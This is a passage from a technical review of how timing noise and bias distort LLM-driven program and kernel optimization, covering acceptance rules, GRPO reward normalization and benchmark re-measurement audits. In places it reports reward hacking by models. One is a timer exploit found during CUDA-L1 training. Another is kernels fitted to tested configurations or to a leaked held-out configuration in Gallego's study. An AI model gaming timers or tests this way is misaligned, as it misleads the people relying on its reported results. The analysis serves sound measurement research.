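Here μ is the average true effect of an edit, *s* is the spread of true effects and *e* is the standard error of the comparison. If edits slow the program by 1% on average, with a spread of 1%, a comparison of single readings requires a margin of 8%. With nine readings of each program, the required margin falls to 0.9%. A fixed margin of 1% is therefore large enough with nine readings of each program but far too small with one.

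Stricter rules also reject real improvements. *ScienceClaw* (2026), which studies agents that revise their own methods, calculates this effect for a guard that accepts a change only if two test episodes both improve. If a useless change has a 10% chance of improving each episode and a 10% chance of worsening it, the guard cuts its chance of acceptance from 17% to 1%. For a useful change that improves each episode half the time, the chance falls from 65% to 25%. The guard rejects a larger share of useless changes than of useful ones, but losing the useful ones may still be a serious problem for a search with few good ideas.

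That trade-off may explain why stricter acceptance rules did not improve results in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a pre-registered study with 32 matched pairs of runs. One rule picked a winner on half the test items and confirmed it on the other half. It ended 1.6 percentage points behind keeping whatever scored best, a difference within the margin of error. Another rule required a minimum improvement, calibrated on pilot runs, and ended 2.1 points behind. All the loops reused the same test items, so an incumbent with a lucky score kept that score, which already made it harder to replace. The task was writing instructions. A timing loop that re-measures its incumbent doesn't have this built-in protection, so stricter rules might help it more.

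*A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* describes a rule for accepting changes that is unusually complete for a kernel-optimizing system. The system spent 12 days on three kernels for an unfamiliar accelerator chip. At first it accepted only changes that gained at least 3%, and few passed, because most single changes to the largest kernel gained 1.5 to 3%. Late in the run it switched to timing the candidate and the incumbent in 11 pairs, in alternating order, and passing the candidate if the average log gain was at least 1.64 times its standard error. It could stop after five pairs if that ratio was above 4 or below −2. A submission to the contest's grader also needed an estimated gain of at least 0.5%.

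With 2% noise per reading and no early stopping, about 7% of useless edits would pass this test. The false improvement accumulated over 50 edits would be about 5% instead of 56%, but each edit would require 22 device runs. In practice, small generator programs produced 337 variants, of which four won a preliminary race and one passed the test. The final kernels averaged 9.29 times the baseline's speed and placed seventh of 79 teams. A separate grader timed them, so lucky readings at individual steps didn't inflate that figure. There was no comparison run, however, so it is unknown how much the test contributed.

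Early stopping needs a high threshold, like the 4 in that rule. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), which studies a loop that improves robot controllers, simulated an ordinary significance test that checks the results after each batch and stops at the first significant one. The test promoted useless changes 16% of the time, three times the intended rate. The paper also replayed an earlier rule that required a lead of eight percentage points, and reproduced a champion with a recorded success rate of 63% but a true rate of 56.5%. Raising the required lead to 12 points roughly halved false promotions but still left the winner's score 5.2 points too high.

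### Contests in training speed

People who compete to train small language models quickly have had to write such rules down. The *modded nanogpt* contest requires a validation loss (prediction error on held-out text) of at most 3.28. Results vary between training runs, so entrants must submit enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that their average meets the target. *record submissions*, the rules of a contest for models trained in under ten minutes, also requires an improvement of at least 0.005 nats, a unit of loss. These tests guard against lucky training runs, which are a separate problem from lucky timings. The first contest's record table shows that timing conditions matter too, since record 21 went from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes when the organizers re-timed it under updated rules.

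Another track of the same contest counts training steps, which avoids the clock but still requires results to clear a statistical noise floor. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs on this track and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. One agent's log records a promising candidate that the noise floor blocked. The agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. When the researchers had them test removing each component, one thorough round saved about 20 steps by deleting harmful parts. A keep-if-better loop never retests an edit it has accepted, so this kind of pruning can remove false improvements that the acceptance rule let through.

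Significance tests designed for one submission are weaker when an agent can try thousands. Of 1,000 variants whose true speed exactly equals the target, about ten would pass at p < 0.01 by luck, so a variant that passes has to be judged on new timing runs.

A different check is to test the improvements on a second model, as in Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, the project on which AutoKernel is based. Its agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster (Fortune, 2026). If the loop compared each result with a stored best score, 700 useless edits would have set only about six new records by luck. The speedup on the larger model is good evidence that the 20 changes help as a group, though some of them may do nothing.

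### Lucky scores in the model's prompt

A program with a lucky time can influence many later candidates without ever being the incumbent. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) describes systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which keep a database of scored programs. At each step, the system samples a parent and a few other programs as inspiration from the database and includes them in the model's prompt.

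CUDA-L1, a system for training a model to write GPU kernels, makes the scores central. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, store every successful kernel from training and group the kernels into buckets by speedup. For each prompt they draw two different buckets, favoring those with high scores, and take one random kernel from each. The probability of drawing bucket *i* is proportional to

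$$\exp\left(\frac{\bar{s}_i-\mu_s}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the bucket's average score, $\mu_s$ the average over buckets and τ a setting that controls how strongly high scores dominate. With τ at 0.1, a bucket at 1.2 would be 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one at 1.1. A kernel that moves up a bucket through a timing error therefore tends to appear in more prompts.

The model must then write an analysis of which kernels are faster and why before it designs a new one. DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* (2025), a blog post about the system, gives an example with kernels at 1.2, 2.8 and 1.5 times the baseline's speed, which includes the question "Why is kernel_v2 so much faster?" The question is reasonable when the gap is as large as 2.8 to 1.5. But two equally fast kernels, each timed once with 2% noise, will differ by 2.3% on average, and the sampling rule picks kernels from different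 buckets. If the buckets are narrow enough to separate two such kernels, the model has to explain a difference in speed that doesn't exist. It can nearly always find some difference in the code to use as an explanation, and it will base the next kernel on it.

The risk is smaller in CUDA-L1 than in a system that copies its prompts but times candidates less thoroughly, because CUDA-L1 times each candidate for 30 minutes on a dedicated GPU. Measurement bias could still go undetected, because the system repeats a measurement on a second GPU only if the speedup is above 3 or more than twice the previous best. A kernel with a false speedup of 1.2 would therefore enter the database without a second measurement. Scores inflated by cheating spread the same way, including those from the timer exploit the model found during training.

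Li and colleagues report an average speedup of 3.12 with their rule for sampling examples by score, 2.14 with randomly chosen examples, and 2.41 with ordinary GRPO. Sampling by score helps a great deal when the scores are mostly right, but the comparison doesn't measure the harm from wrong scores.

Lessons drawn from noisy scores can persist after the scores are corrected. *GPU Kernel Optimization Beyond Full Builds* describes a system that summarizes the optimizations that seemed effective and gives them to the model in later rounds as hints or constraints. If an optimization seemed effective only because of noise, re-timing the program would correct its score but leave the advice in the prompt. A harness can reduce this risk by re-timing the programs side by side before asking the model to compare them, and by asking for an explanation only when the difference is clearly larger than the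 noise.

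## What timing errors do to reinforcement learning updates

Reinforcement learning on measured speed turns timing errors into many small changes in the model's weights. Whether these errors cancel out depends on the type of error and on how the harness turns a time into a reward.

### Luck averages out and bias doesn't

GRPO and related methods estimate the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the model's weights θ to raise the expected reward *J*:

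$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes program *y* in response to prompt *x*, and $R(y)$ is the program's reward. The gradient of the log probability is the direction of weight change that makes *y* more likely, and each sampled program moves the weights in that direction in proportion to its reward.

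Suppose the reward is the measured log speedup, which is the true gain $g(y)$ plus a bias $b(y)$ plus noise ε. If the noise averages zero for every program, its contribution to the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid y]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = 0$$

The expected update is therefore the same as with a perfect clock. An error that is equal for all programs also leaves the expected update unchanged, because the gradient of the log probability averages to zero. For example, a slow baseline reading that raises all 16 log speedups in a group by the same amount has no effect on the expected update.

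Timing noise makes each update less accurate by adding $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2\right]$ to the variance of a single program's contribution. With real differences of 1% and noise of 3%, as in the earlier selection example, the rewards have ten times the variance of the true gains. Training then needs roughly ten times as many samples to make an update as accurate as it would be without noise.

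With fewer samples, the model can develop arbitrary preferences. For example, it may favor one of two equally fast ways to write a loop because a few early samples happened to get fast timings. But it can't learn to produce programs that get lucky timings, because nothing in the source code predicts which run will be interrupted next.

The agent can learn to exploit bias in the timing measurements. The term $\mathbb{E}[b(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$ is the gradient of the average bias, so training increases the bias just as it increases the true gain. Suppose half of 1,000 sampled programs use a trick that measures 1% faster in the harness but does nothing for users. With 3% noise, the difference between the two halves' averages has a standard error of only 0.19%. The 1% bias is much larger than that, so training will favor the trick as if it were a real 1% improvement. Taking more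 samples makes the bias easier to learn, because averaging reduces the random error but not the bias.

A model can learn to exploit a timing bias only if the bias depends on something the model controls. For example, it can learn to write kernels that rely on a warm cache or suit the one array size in the test. But it can hardly predict which source code will produce a lucky memory layout, so over thousands of different programs the layout acts mostly as noise. A fast GPU also acts mostly as noise if the harness assigns GPUs at random. Some errors that would skew a search loop for hours are therefore fairly harmless in training.

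### Rewards that favor unsteady programs

The cancellation depends on the noise being added to the reward. Suppose instead that the harness gives a reward of 1 if the measured gain is over 5% and 0 otherwise. A program with no real gain passes about 16% of the time if its timing noise is 5%, and less than one time in a million if its noise is 1%. If the model can make its programs noisier, for instance by adding more communication between the CPU and GPU, training will push it to do so. The incentive reverses for programs whose true gain is above the threshold. A program with a true gain of 10% passes 84% of the time with 5% noise and practically always with 1%.

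More generally, if the reward is a smooth function *f* of the measured log gain, and the true log gain is *g*, the average reward is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[f(g+\varepsilon)] \approx f(g) + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(g)\,\sigma^2$$

Noise raises the average reward where the reward curve bends upward and lowers it where the curve bends downward. The plain speedup ratio bends upward, so averaging it slightly favors noisy programs. A cap bends the curve downward. With a cap of 3 and 5% noise, a program that is really three times as fast as the baseline earns 2.94 on average. A floor bends the curve upward. If the harness counts every slowdown as zero gain, a program no faster than the baseline appears to gain 2% on average with 5% noise.

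Objectives that reward the best of *k* attempts also favor lucky measurements. If 16 programs are equally fast, the one with the fastest measured time will appear 8.8% faster than it is when the noise is 5%, and 1.8% faster when the noise is 1%. Rewarding each program's lowest reading has the same effect if errors can make readings too low as well as too high.

*RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward with a floor, a cap and two thresholds. It trains the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on tasks that each come with a simple baseline and a faster expert solution. A correct program earns the fraction of the gap between the two that it closes, limited to between 0 and 1. It earns a further 0.16 for beating the baseline and 0.10 for at least matching the expert, and every correct program gets at least 0.15. During training, the harness measures run time only once.

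The effect of noise on this reward depends on the gap between the baseline and expert runtimes. Suppose the baseline takes 10.0 milliseconds, the expert solution takes 9.5, and a candidate is exactly as fast as the baseline. With 5% noise, the candidate appears to match the expert about 16% of the time and then earns the maximum reward of 1.26. Its average reward is about 0.49, compared with 0.23 at 1% noise. If the expert solution takes 5.0 milliseconds instead, the averages are 0.19 and 0.16, so the extra noise raises the average reward much less. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a meaningful gap between baseline and expert.

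The training algorithm may also add a bias. PPO and GRPO limit how far one update can change the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word), often to about 20%. A token with a probability of 50% can then rise to 60%, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a dispute over why language models reportedly improved at reasoning when trained on random rewards. One group of researchers attributes the gains to this asymmetry between likely and unlikely tokens. Another attributes them to other features of the algorithms and to flawed evaluations, and found that random rewards gave no consistent benefit and sometimes did harm. If the first group is right, even timing noise that averages to zero could strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

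### Equally fast programs in GRPO

In GRPO, a program's score relative to its group, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes toward or away from that program:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The division causes trouble when all the programs are equally fast. In the first of these two groups, every program runs at the baseline's speed, and the measured speedups differ only because of 0.1% timing jitter. In the second group, the programs' actual speeds differ.

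| Program | Speedup, jitter only | Advantage | Speedup, real differences | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1.001 | +1.41 | 2.0 | +1.41 |
| B | 1.000 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | 1.000 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.999 | −1.41 | 1.0 | −1.41 |

The update pushes the model toward A as strongly in the first group as in the second, where A is twice as fast as D. Longer timing runs would not solve this, because cutting the jitter from 0.1% to 0.01% would shrink the standard deviation by the same factor and leave the advantages unchanged. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant of 0.0001 would reduce the first group's advantages by only about an eighth.

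If the jitter is symmetric, these false advantages still average zero, so they mostly just add variance. But timing errors are often skewed, and then the division also creates a bias. Suppose one program always scores 1.00, and another scores 1.01 except in one run out of 50, when a delay lowers its score to 0.51. Both average exactly 1.00. In a group of two, the higher score gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1, whatever the gap. The erratic program therefore gets an average advantage of +0.96, and training strongly favors it. Without the division, its average advantage would be zero.

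Pass/fail rewards rarely cause this problem, because a group whose programs all pass or all fail has identical rewards and produces no update. Researchers usually worry about having too many such groups. In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write kernels for AMD's GPUs. They calculate that with a 6% success rate and groups of eight, about 61% of groups would produce no update. But measured times almost never tie, so a group of equally fast programs still produces an update.

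*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that these three popular training methods differ in how they treat the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. DAPO would therefore discard a group of identical pass/fail rewards but keep the group with 0.1% jitter.

Timing jitter has little effect on the advantages when the group contains an incorrect program, because the failure raises the standard deviation of the rewards. With Kevin's reward of 0.3 plus the speedup, a group of 15 correct programs at baseline speed and one failure has a standard deviation of about 0.31. A timing error that changes the reward by 0.001 then changes the advantage by only 0.003. Jitter matters most once the model reliably writes correct programs of similar speed, which is likely to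 happen late in training or on easy tasks.

### What dropping the division gives up

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", is the most direct fix. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed it for mathematics problems. They objected that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. Dr. GRPO uses only the difference from the average:

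$$A_i = R_i-\text{mean}(R)$$

In the example, program A's advantage becomes 0.001 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, so the real difference counts 500 times as much as the jitter. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the length of each response, a step that had encouraged long wrong answers. The paper's experiments measure accuracy and response length in mathematics, so they don't test the benefit for timing, which follows from the formula.

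*AMDKernelVault* provides the strongest direct report, in which training collapsed with the division but not without it. The paper says the division turned small differences in reward into large, unstable updates. But its summary table describes a different problem, with advantages shrinking to about 0.00000001. The rewards also included partial credit for code that compiled, which bunches many scores at the same values. The report is good evidence that the division can cause instability in kernel training, but it doesn't show that timing noise caused the collapse.

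Even without the division, the average includes the program's own reward, which shrinks the expected update by a factor of $1-1/N$ in a group of *N*. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing each program with the average of the others. When a model was trained this way to revise kernels over three turns, it produced more kernels at least as fast as the reference at every turn than a model trained with the ordinary average, which stopped improving after about 200 steps. With 16 programs, the shrinkage is only 6% and would act like a slightly lower learning rate. The larger benefit in the experiment may come from later turns, where some attempts have dropped out and the groups are smaller, or it may partly be chance.

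Dividing by the group's standard deviation also has benefits, which Dr. GRPO loses by omitting it. The division puts tasks on a common scale. Without it, a task whose speedups range from 1 to 20 produces far larger updates than one where the best possible speedup is 1.1, though using log speedups reduces the gap. The division also limits the effect of a single false reading. In a group of *N* programs, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{N-1}$, or about 3.9 for 16 programs. Without the division, a false speedup of 100 in a group whose other 15 programs run at baseline speed would have an advantage of about 93.

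Experiments on mathematics problems have given conflicting results on whether the division helps overall. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), a small model trained with it reached 87.1% on the harder part of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 85.3% with a single standard deviation for all prompts and 84.2% with REINFORCE, an older and simpler method. The order was the same on two other sets of problems, with three training runs for each result. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), however, the division generally made final performance worse on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Neither experiment involved timing noise, so the case for dropping the division is stronger when rewards come from timing measurements than these results alone suggest.

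### How published rewards treat noise

Run time was a training reward before language models wrote the programs. DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) used reinforcement learning to find faster sorting routines in assembly code, and for some of them it rewarded fewer instructions instead of a shorter measured time. In He and Yoneki (2025), in *CuAsmRL*, an agent reorders the machine instructions of a GPU kernel one swap at a time. After each swap, it receives the time saved as a percentage of the original run time:

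$$R_i = 100\,\frac{T_{i-1}-T_i}{T_0}$$

Repeated measurements typically agreed to within about 1%, so many individual rewards could be mostly noise. But if the harness reuses each stored time for the next comparison, every intermediate error is added to one reward and subtracted from the next. The total reward then depends only on the first and last readings, except for a small effect from weighting later rewards less. False gains therefore don't accumulate as they do in a search loop that re-times its incumbent. He and Yoneki still save the fastest version measured during training, so that choice is subject to the winner's curse. In separate benchmark runs, the kernels were 9% faster on average.

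Rewards need a limit because some false readings are large, and the limit's effect depends on whether it applies to the speedup itself or to a standardized reward. *DR. KERNEL* caps the speedup at 3 to keep rare timing faults from producing huge rewards. For CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues first standardize the rewards, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and then clip them to between −1.5 and 1.5. They justify this limit by saying that a 1.5-fold speedup is already significant. After standardizing, however, 1.5 means 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which could be a speedup of 1.01 or 50.

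Clipping advantages after dividing by the standard deviation preserves less of the real information than capping speedups beforehand. Suppose a group of 16 contains one false speedup of 100, eight programs at 1 and seven at 2. The false speedup raises the standard deviation to about 24, so the advantages of programs at 1 and 2 differ by only 0.04. Clipping reduces the false speedup's advantage from 3.9 to 1.5 but doesn't change that difference. If the harness caps speedups at 3 before standardizing, the difference is 1.6. Neither limit affects the group with 0.1% jitter, whose advantages of 1.41 are within the clipping range.

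CUDA-L1 also rounds speedups to two decimal places toward 1, which does help with jitter. Every value between 0.99 and 1.01 becomes exactly 1.00, so a group of useless edits on a quiet machine has identical rewards and produces no update. Rounding helps less away from the baseline. Two equally fast programs measured at 1.119 and 1.121 receive 1.11 and 1.12, and the division turns this small difference into a full-sized update.

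*AMDKernelVault* uses a curve that is almost flat near the baseline. For a speedup *s* of at least 1, the speed part of the reward is

$$\min\left(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\right)$$

which reaches its limit at a speedup of 4. Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, use the ordinary base-2 logarithm, limited to between −0.5 and 4, so speedups above 16 earn nothing extra. They then subtract half the coefficient of variation over five runs.

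The next table shows how much higher each reward is for an apparent or real gain than for a correct program at exactly the baseline's speed. The values leave out the penalty for variation and are not divided by the group's standard deviation.

| Reward | False speedup of 1.05 | Real speedup of 2 | False speedup of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain speedup | 0.05 | 1 | 99 |
| *DR. KERNEL* | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
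| *AMDKernelVault* | 0.002 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| Mahmud and colleagues | 0.07 | 1 | 4 |
| Jing and colleagues, expert twice as fast as baseline | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

With the *AMDKernelVault* reward, a 5% gain, whether real or false, is worth about 1/200 as much as a real doubling of speed. This limits the effect of timing errors near the baseline, but it makes the reward a poor choice for mature code, where small improvements matter. The protection weakens as programs get faster. At a speedup of 3, a 5% timing error changes the reward by about 0.09, over 40 times as much as at the baseline. The flat part of the curve reduces the effect of noise only because the system doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would scale even differences of 0.002 up to the size of large ones.

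Mahmud and colleagues directly penalize programs whose run times vary. A coefficient of variation of 5% brings a penalty of 0.025, equivalent to a slowdown of about 2%, and one of 34% brings a penalty of 0.17, equivalent to a slowdown of about 12%. This can offset part of the advantage that noisy programs get from a floor or a threshold. It does not correct measurement bias, since all five runs can be wrong in the same way. It also counts against very short kernels, whose times vary more, but is too small to outweigh a large real speedup.

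Most of these choices have a rationale but no experiment that isolates their effect. The comparison of training methods for CUDA-L1 changes how the system picks examples for its prompts but leaves the clipping in place. Mahmud and colleagues tested their execution reward as a whole, with and without a structural reward, which a small neural network calculates from features of the code such as its memory access pattern. On KernelBench, the average speedup was 6.41 with both rewards, 4.3 with only the execution reward and 3.7 with only the structural one. Adding the structural reward may have helped partly because it is always the same for the same code, but it also gives the model information that run time alone doesn't. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty for variation.

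Jing and colleagues did test parts of their reward separately. They give failed programs between −0.05 and 0.10 depending on how far they got, from no usable code to a program that runs but gives a wrong answer. These scores don't depend on the clock, and they separate programs in groups where nothing works yet. On 306 test tasks, measured with the median of three runs, the results were:

| Training reward | Correct programs | Faster than baseline |
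|---|---:|---:|
| Full reward | 54.6% | 46.4% |
| Without the bonus for beating the baseline | 40.5% | 32.0% |
| Without the bonus for matching the expert | 39.9% | 31.1% |
| Without separate scores for failures | 39.5% | 31.1% |
| Run time only | 37.9% | 31.7% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% |

The full reward did best, and training on run time alone did no better on speed than training on correctness alone. Chambon and colleagues also found that simply adding run time to the reward barely helped, and they name timing noise and unstable GRPO updates among the causes. The results for the separate parts are harder to believe. Removing any one of the reward's three parts lowered correctness by 14 or 15 percentage points, even when the missing part was a bonus of 0.10 for correct programs as fast as an expert's. Each version was trained only once, with the same random seed, so some of the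 drop may be chance. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that these results can't establish that each part is necessary.

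## Which reported speedups survive re-measurement

A speedup can be false for three reasons, and each needs a different test. A speedup that came from a lucky measurement disappears when the harness times the same program again in the same setup. A program fitted to the setup keeps its advantage there but loses it on another machine or input. A speedup from timer exploitation, in which a program does some of its work outside the timed period, lasts until someone fixes the harness.

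| Cause of the false gain | Test that exposes it | What can still be wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | Time the program again in the same setup | Fitting, timer exploitation |
| Fitting to the setup | Time it on other machines, builds or inputs | Timer exploitation |
| Timer exploitation | Repair the harness and time it again | Fitting |

A single reported speedup can combine luck, timing error and fitting to the benchmark with real improvement. Suppose a kernel measures 3.00 times as fast as its baseline. Careful re-timing in the same harness gives 2.90, because the first reading was slightly lucky. The harness also fails to time work that the kernel does in the background, and once an engineer fixes this, the speedup is 1.30. On the array sizes that users have, it is 1.05. On a log scale, where the parts add up, luck made up about 3% of the original gain, timing error 73%, fitting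 to the benchmark 19% and real improvement 4%.

Timing a program on a new machine also introduces new noise, so a speedup that disappears there may have been a lucky measurement, fitted to the original setup, or both. To tell which, the engineer also has to time the program again on the original machine. Fitting can be accidental, as with a favorable memory layout, or it can come from code written for the test conditions.

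### Human patches on four kinds of machine

The largest of the recent audits re-measured code written by people. Benchmarks for agents that speed up existing software usually include a reference patch for each task, the edit a human developer made to solve it. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replayed all 740 reference patches from three such benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency. They ran each patch three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine (two with Intel processors and two with AMD), for 12 replays per patch.

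Each benchmark has its own rule for accepting a patch as a real optimization. GSO requires every selected test to run at least 1.2 times as fast as before, or 1.1 times for some tasks with few tests. SWE-Perf times each version 20 times, drops outliers, and requires a statistical test to support a gain of more than 5%. SWE-fficiency requires the average time saved to exceed twice the standard deviation of the patched program's run times. Chen and colleagues applied these original rules to every replay:

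| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference patches | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Faster than the original code in all 12 replays | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 replays | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in run time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median spread across replays, in percentage points | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

Six tasks would not run on every machine, and they count as failures.

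Passing all 12 replays is a demanding standard, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may reject usable tasks. If every GSO patch had an independent 92% chance of passing each replay, only about 37% would pass them all, close to the 38% that did. Most of the GSO failures are mild. Of the 63 patches that failed at least one replay, 52 still beat the original code in every replay, but not always by enough on every test.

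### Small effects in SWE-Perf

SWE-Perf did far worse than the other two because most of its patches had small effects, even though its results varied least from replay to replay. Of the 138 patches that ran, 101 had a median change within five percentage points of zero. The typical spread was 43 times the median effect, compared with 0.07 times for GSO and 0.04 for SWE-fficiency. A timing shift of two points can make a patch that saves 0.03% look like an improvement in one replay and a slowdown in the next, but a patch that halves the run time would still show a clear speedup.

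Chen and colleagues suggest that the choice of tests is partly responsible. SWE-Perf reuses the projects' existing unit tests, whereas the other two benchmarks mostly use workloads meant to stress performance. A unit test may spend little time in the optimized code. If a patch makes a function twice as fast but that function accounts for only 2% of the test's runtime, the runtime falls by 1%.

However, the 0.03% counts only the gain that SWE-Perf's statistical test supports, rather than the full difference in run time, so a real improvement of 1 or 2% may score almost nothing. This somewhat exaggerates the contrast with the other benchmarks, but it can't explain a gap between 0.03% and 54%.

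It is less clear how these patches originally passed a 5% threshold. Either the original timings were much noisier than the replays, or the gains depended on the original machine and software. Noisy timings would produce a winner's curse, because accepting only patches that measure above a threshold favors lucky ones. But if a useless patch's score had normal errors with a standard deviation of only 1.41 points, it would exceed 5% about once in 5,000 attempts, so collecting 100 such patches would take about half a million attempts. The audit's headline counts can't separate the two explanations, because they combine repeated rounds on one machine, which test for luck, with changes of machine, which test whether the patches were fitted to the original one.

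Chen and colleagues replayed the reference patches rather than the agents' own, so the counts also don't measure how often AI-written speedups fail. Developers usually have a reason to expect an optimization to work before they time it. An agent that keeps the fastest of several hundred attempts selects much more strongly on measured time, so its small gains may well survive re-measurement less often.

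### Rankings built on uncertain targets

If a reference patch has no measurable effect, an agent that changes nothing will roughly tie with it. The order of two agents on that task then depends mostly on timing errors. Chen and colleagues could not check how much this affects the rankings on SWE-Perf, because SWE-Perf had no comparable public data on agents' patches.

GSO's scoring should be less sensitive to changes of machine. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain et al., 2025) counts a task as solved if the agent's patch reaches 95% of the human patch's speed, and reports that this makes scores resilient to differences between machines. The replay results don't contradict this, because a human patch's speedup could fall below 1.2 times on a new processor while the agent's speedup shrinks in proportion, leaving the ratio between the two unchanged.

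A patch can still pass the 95% threshold by luck. If an agent's patch is really 93% as fast as the human one, and both measured times have 2% noise, it will pass about 23% of the time. Shetty and colleagues also report scores that give credit if any of up to ten attempts succeeds. With ten patches at 93%, the chance that at least one passes rises to 92%. Averaging more runs would lower that chance quickly, but some patches will always be close enough to a fixed threshold to pass or fail by luck.

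Chen and colleagues made a similar best-of-ten comparison by pooling ten public submissions. On 384 of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that passed every replay, at least one submission matched or beat the reference. Some of these may be ties in true speed. If ten patches and the reference were all equally fast and noisy, at least one patch would measure faster than the reference 91% of the time. The leading SWE-fficiency submissions are close to this case, with a median speed almost equal to the reference's.

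Other ranking changes have nothing to do with the clock. Eight submissions appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, which disagree about the order of 9 of the 28 possible pairs. GPT-5 is seventh on one and second on the other. SWE-fficiency divides each submission's speedup by the reference's to get a ratio $r_i$ and combines the *N* tasks with a harmonic mean:

$$\frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(r_i,\,0.001)}$$

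A ratio near zero adds a huge amount to the sum. The worst ten of the 498 tasks account for between 58.5 and 82.8% of the weight, depending on the submission. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task accounts for a third of the weight, about 750 times as much as a task on which it equals the reference. When Chen and colleagues limited the penalty for any single task, six of the eight submissions changed rank without any new timings. A timing error on one of these heavily weighted tasks would also affect the score far more than the same error elsewhere.

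### Kernels tuned to the tested configurations

Fitting is easier to see when agents optimize kernels against a short list of test configurations. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 optimize kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks on an Apple M1 Pro. Each search ran for 10 to 15 rounds, keeping only the best kernel so far and scoring candidates on a few configurations, usually three. The harness then timed the winner on one configuration the search had not used, such as a new array size or a different data distribution.

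Of 65 completed searches, 53 produced a kernel at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting version on the tested configurations. On the held-out configuration, 16 of those 53 kernels (30%) failed to reach that speedup or gave wrong results. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 20% to 44%, even if the searches were independent.

Gallego traced each failure to a cause. In nine cases, the model had tuned only the code path measured during the search. In one cryptographic task, the degree setting was always 2 during the search. Opus wrote a fast branch for degree 2 and left slower general code for everything else. The kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the tested configurations, but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one, which used degree 3 and different arithmetic.

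Another case had no such branch, so checking the code for suspicious conditions would not have revealed the problem. Opus rewrote a shared multiplication routine to use small lookup tables. The tested mode used three copies of the routine in each thread, and the kernel became 2.10 times as fast. The held-out mode used 15 copies, which no longer fitted in the processor's registers, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times its original speed.

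Two more kernels gave wrong answers on code paths that the search never ran. One of them had measured 36.5 times as fast as the original. Three others relied on properties of the test data or its size, including one whose speedup fell from 6.87 to 1.02 times when the data became less evenly spread. The last two failed because of memory bandwidth, not neglect. It limited both the old and the new kernels at the held-out size, so the new ones could not run faster.

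Some of the successes are doubtful too. Three task descriptions accidentally named the held-out configuration, and four winning kernels contained special code for it. Gallego then ran new searches on these tasks with and without the configuration's name in the description. Four of nine searches produced special code when the name was included, and none of those four did when it was removed. In one of the four, the held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68 without the name.

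Luck probably explains few of these failures. Gallego re-timed four starting kernels eight times each, and on three of them the score's coefficient of variation was only 0.1 to 0.6%. At 0.6%, the best of 16 equally fast programs would appear about 1% faster than it is, well short of the 5% needed to count as a win. On the fourth task the variation was about 10%, enough to give the best of 16 an average false speedup of 1.19. Gemini's winner on that task measured 1.40 in the search and 1.01 on the held-out size, so luck may have contributed to the 1.40. But the other two models ended at 1.00 there, which suggests the actual effect was smaller. Re-timing the winners on the original configurations would have settled the question.

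Repeating a search produces a new program, so it does not re-measure the original one. Gallego repeated three searches. One reproduced a good result. Another again produced a fitted kernel, with nearly the same held-out slowdown but a different cause. In the third, on the multiplication task, none of the ten new candidates was faster than the original.

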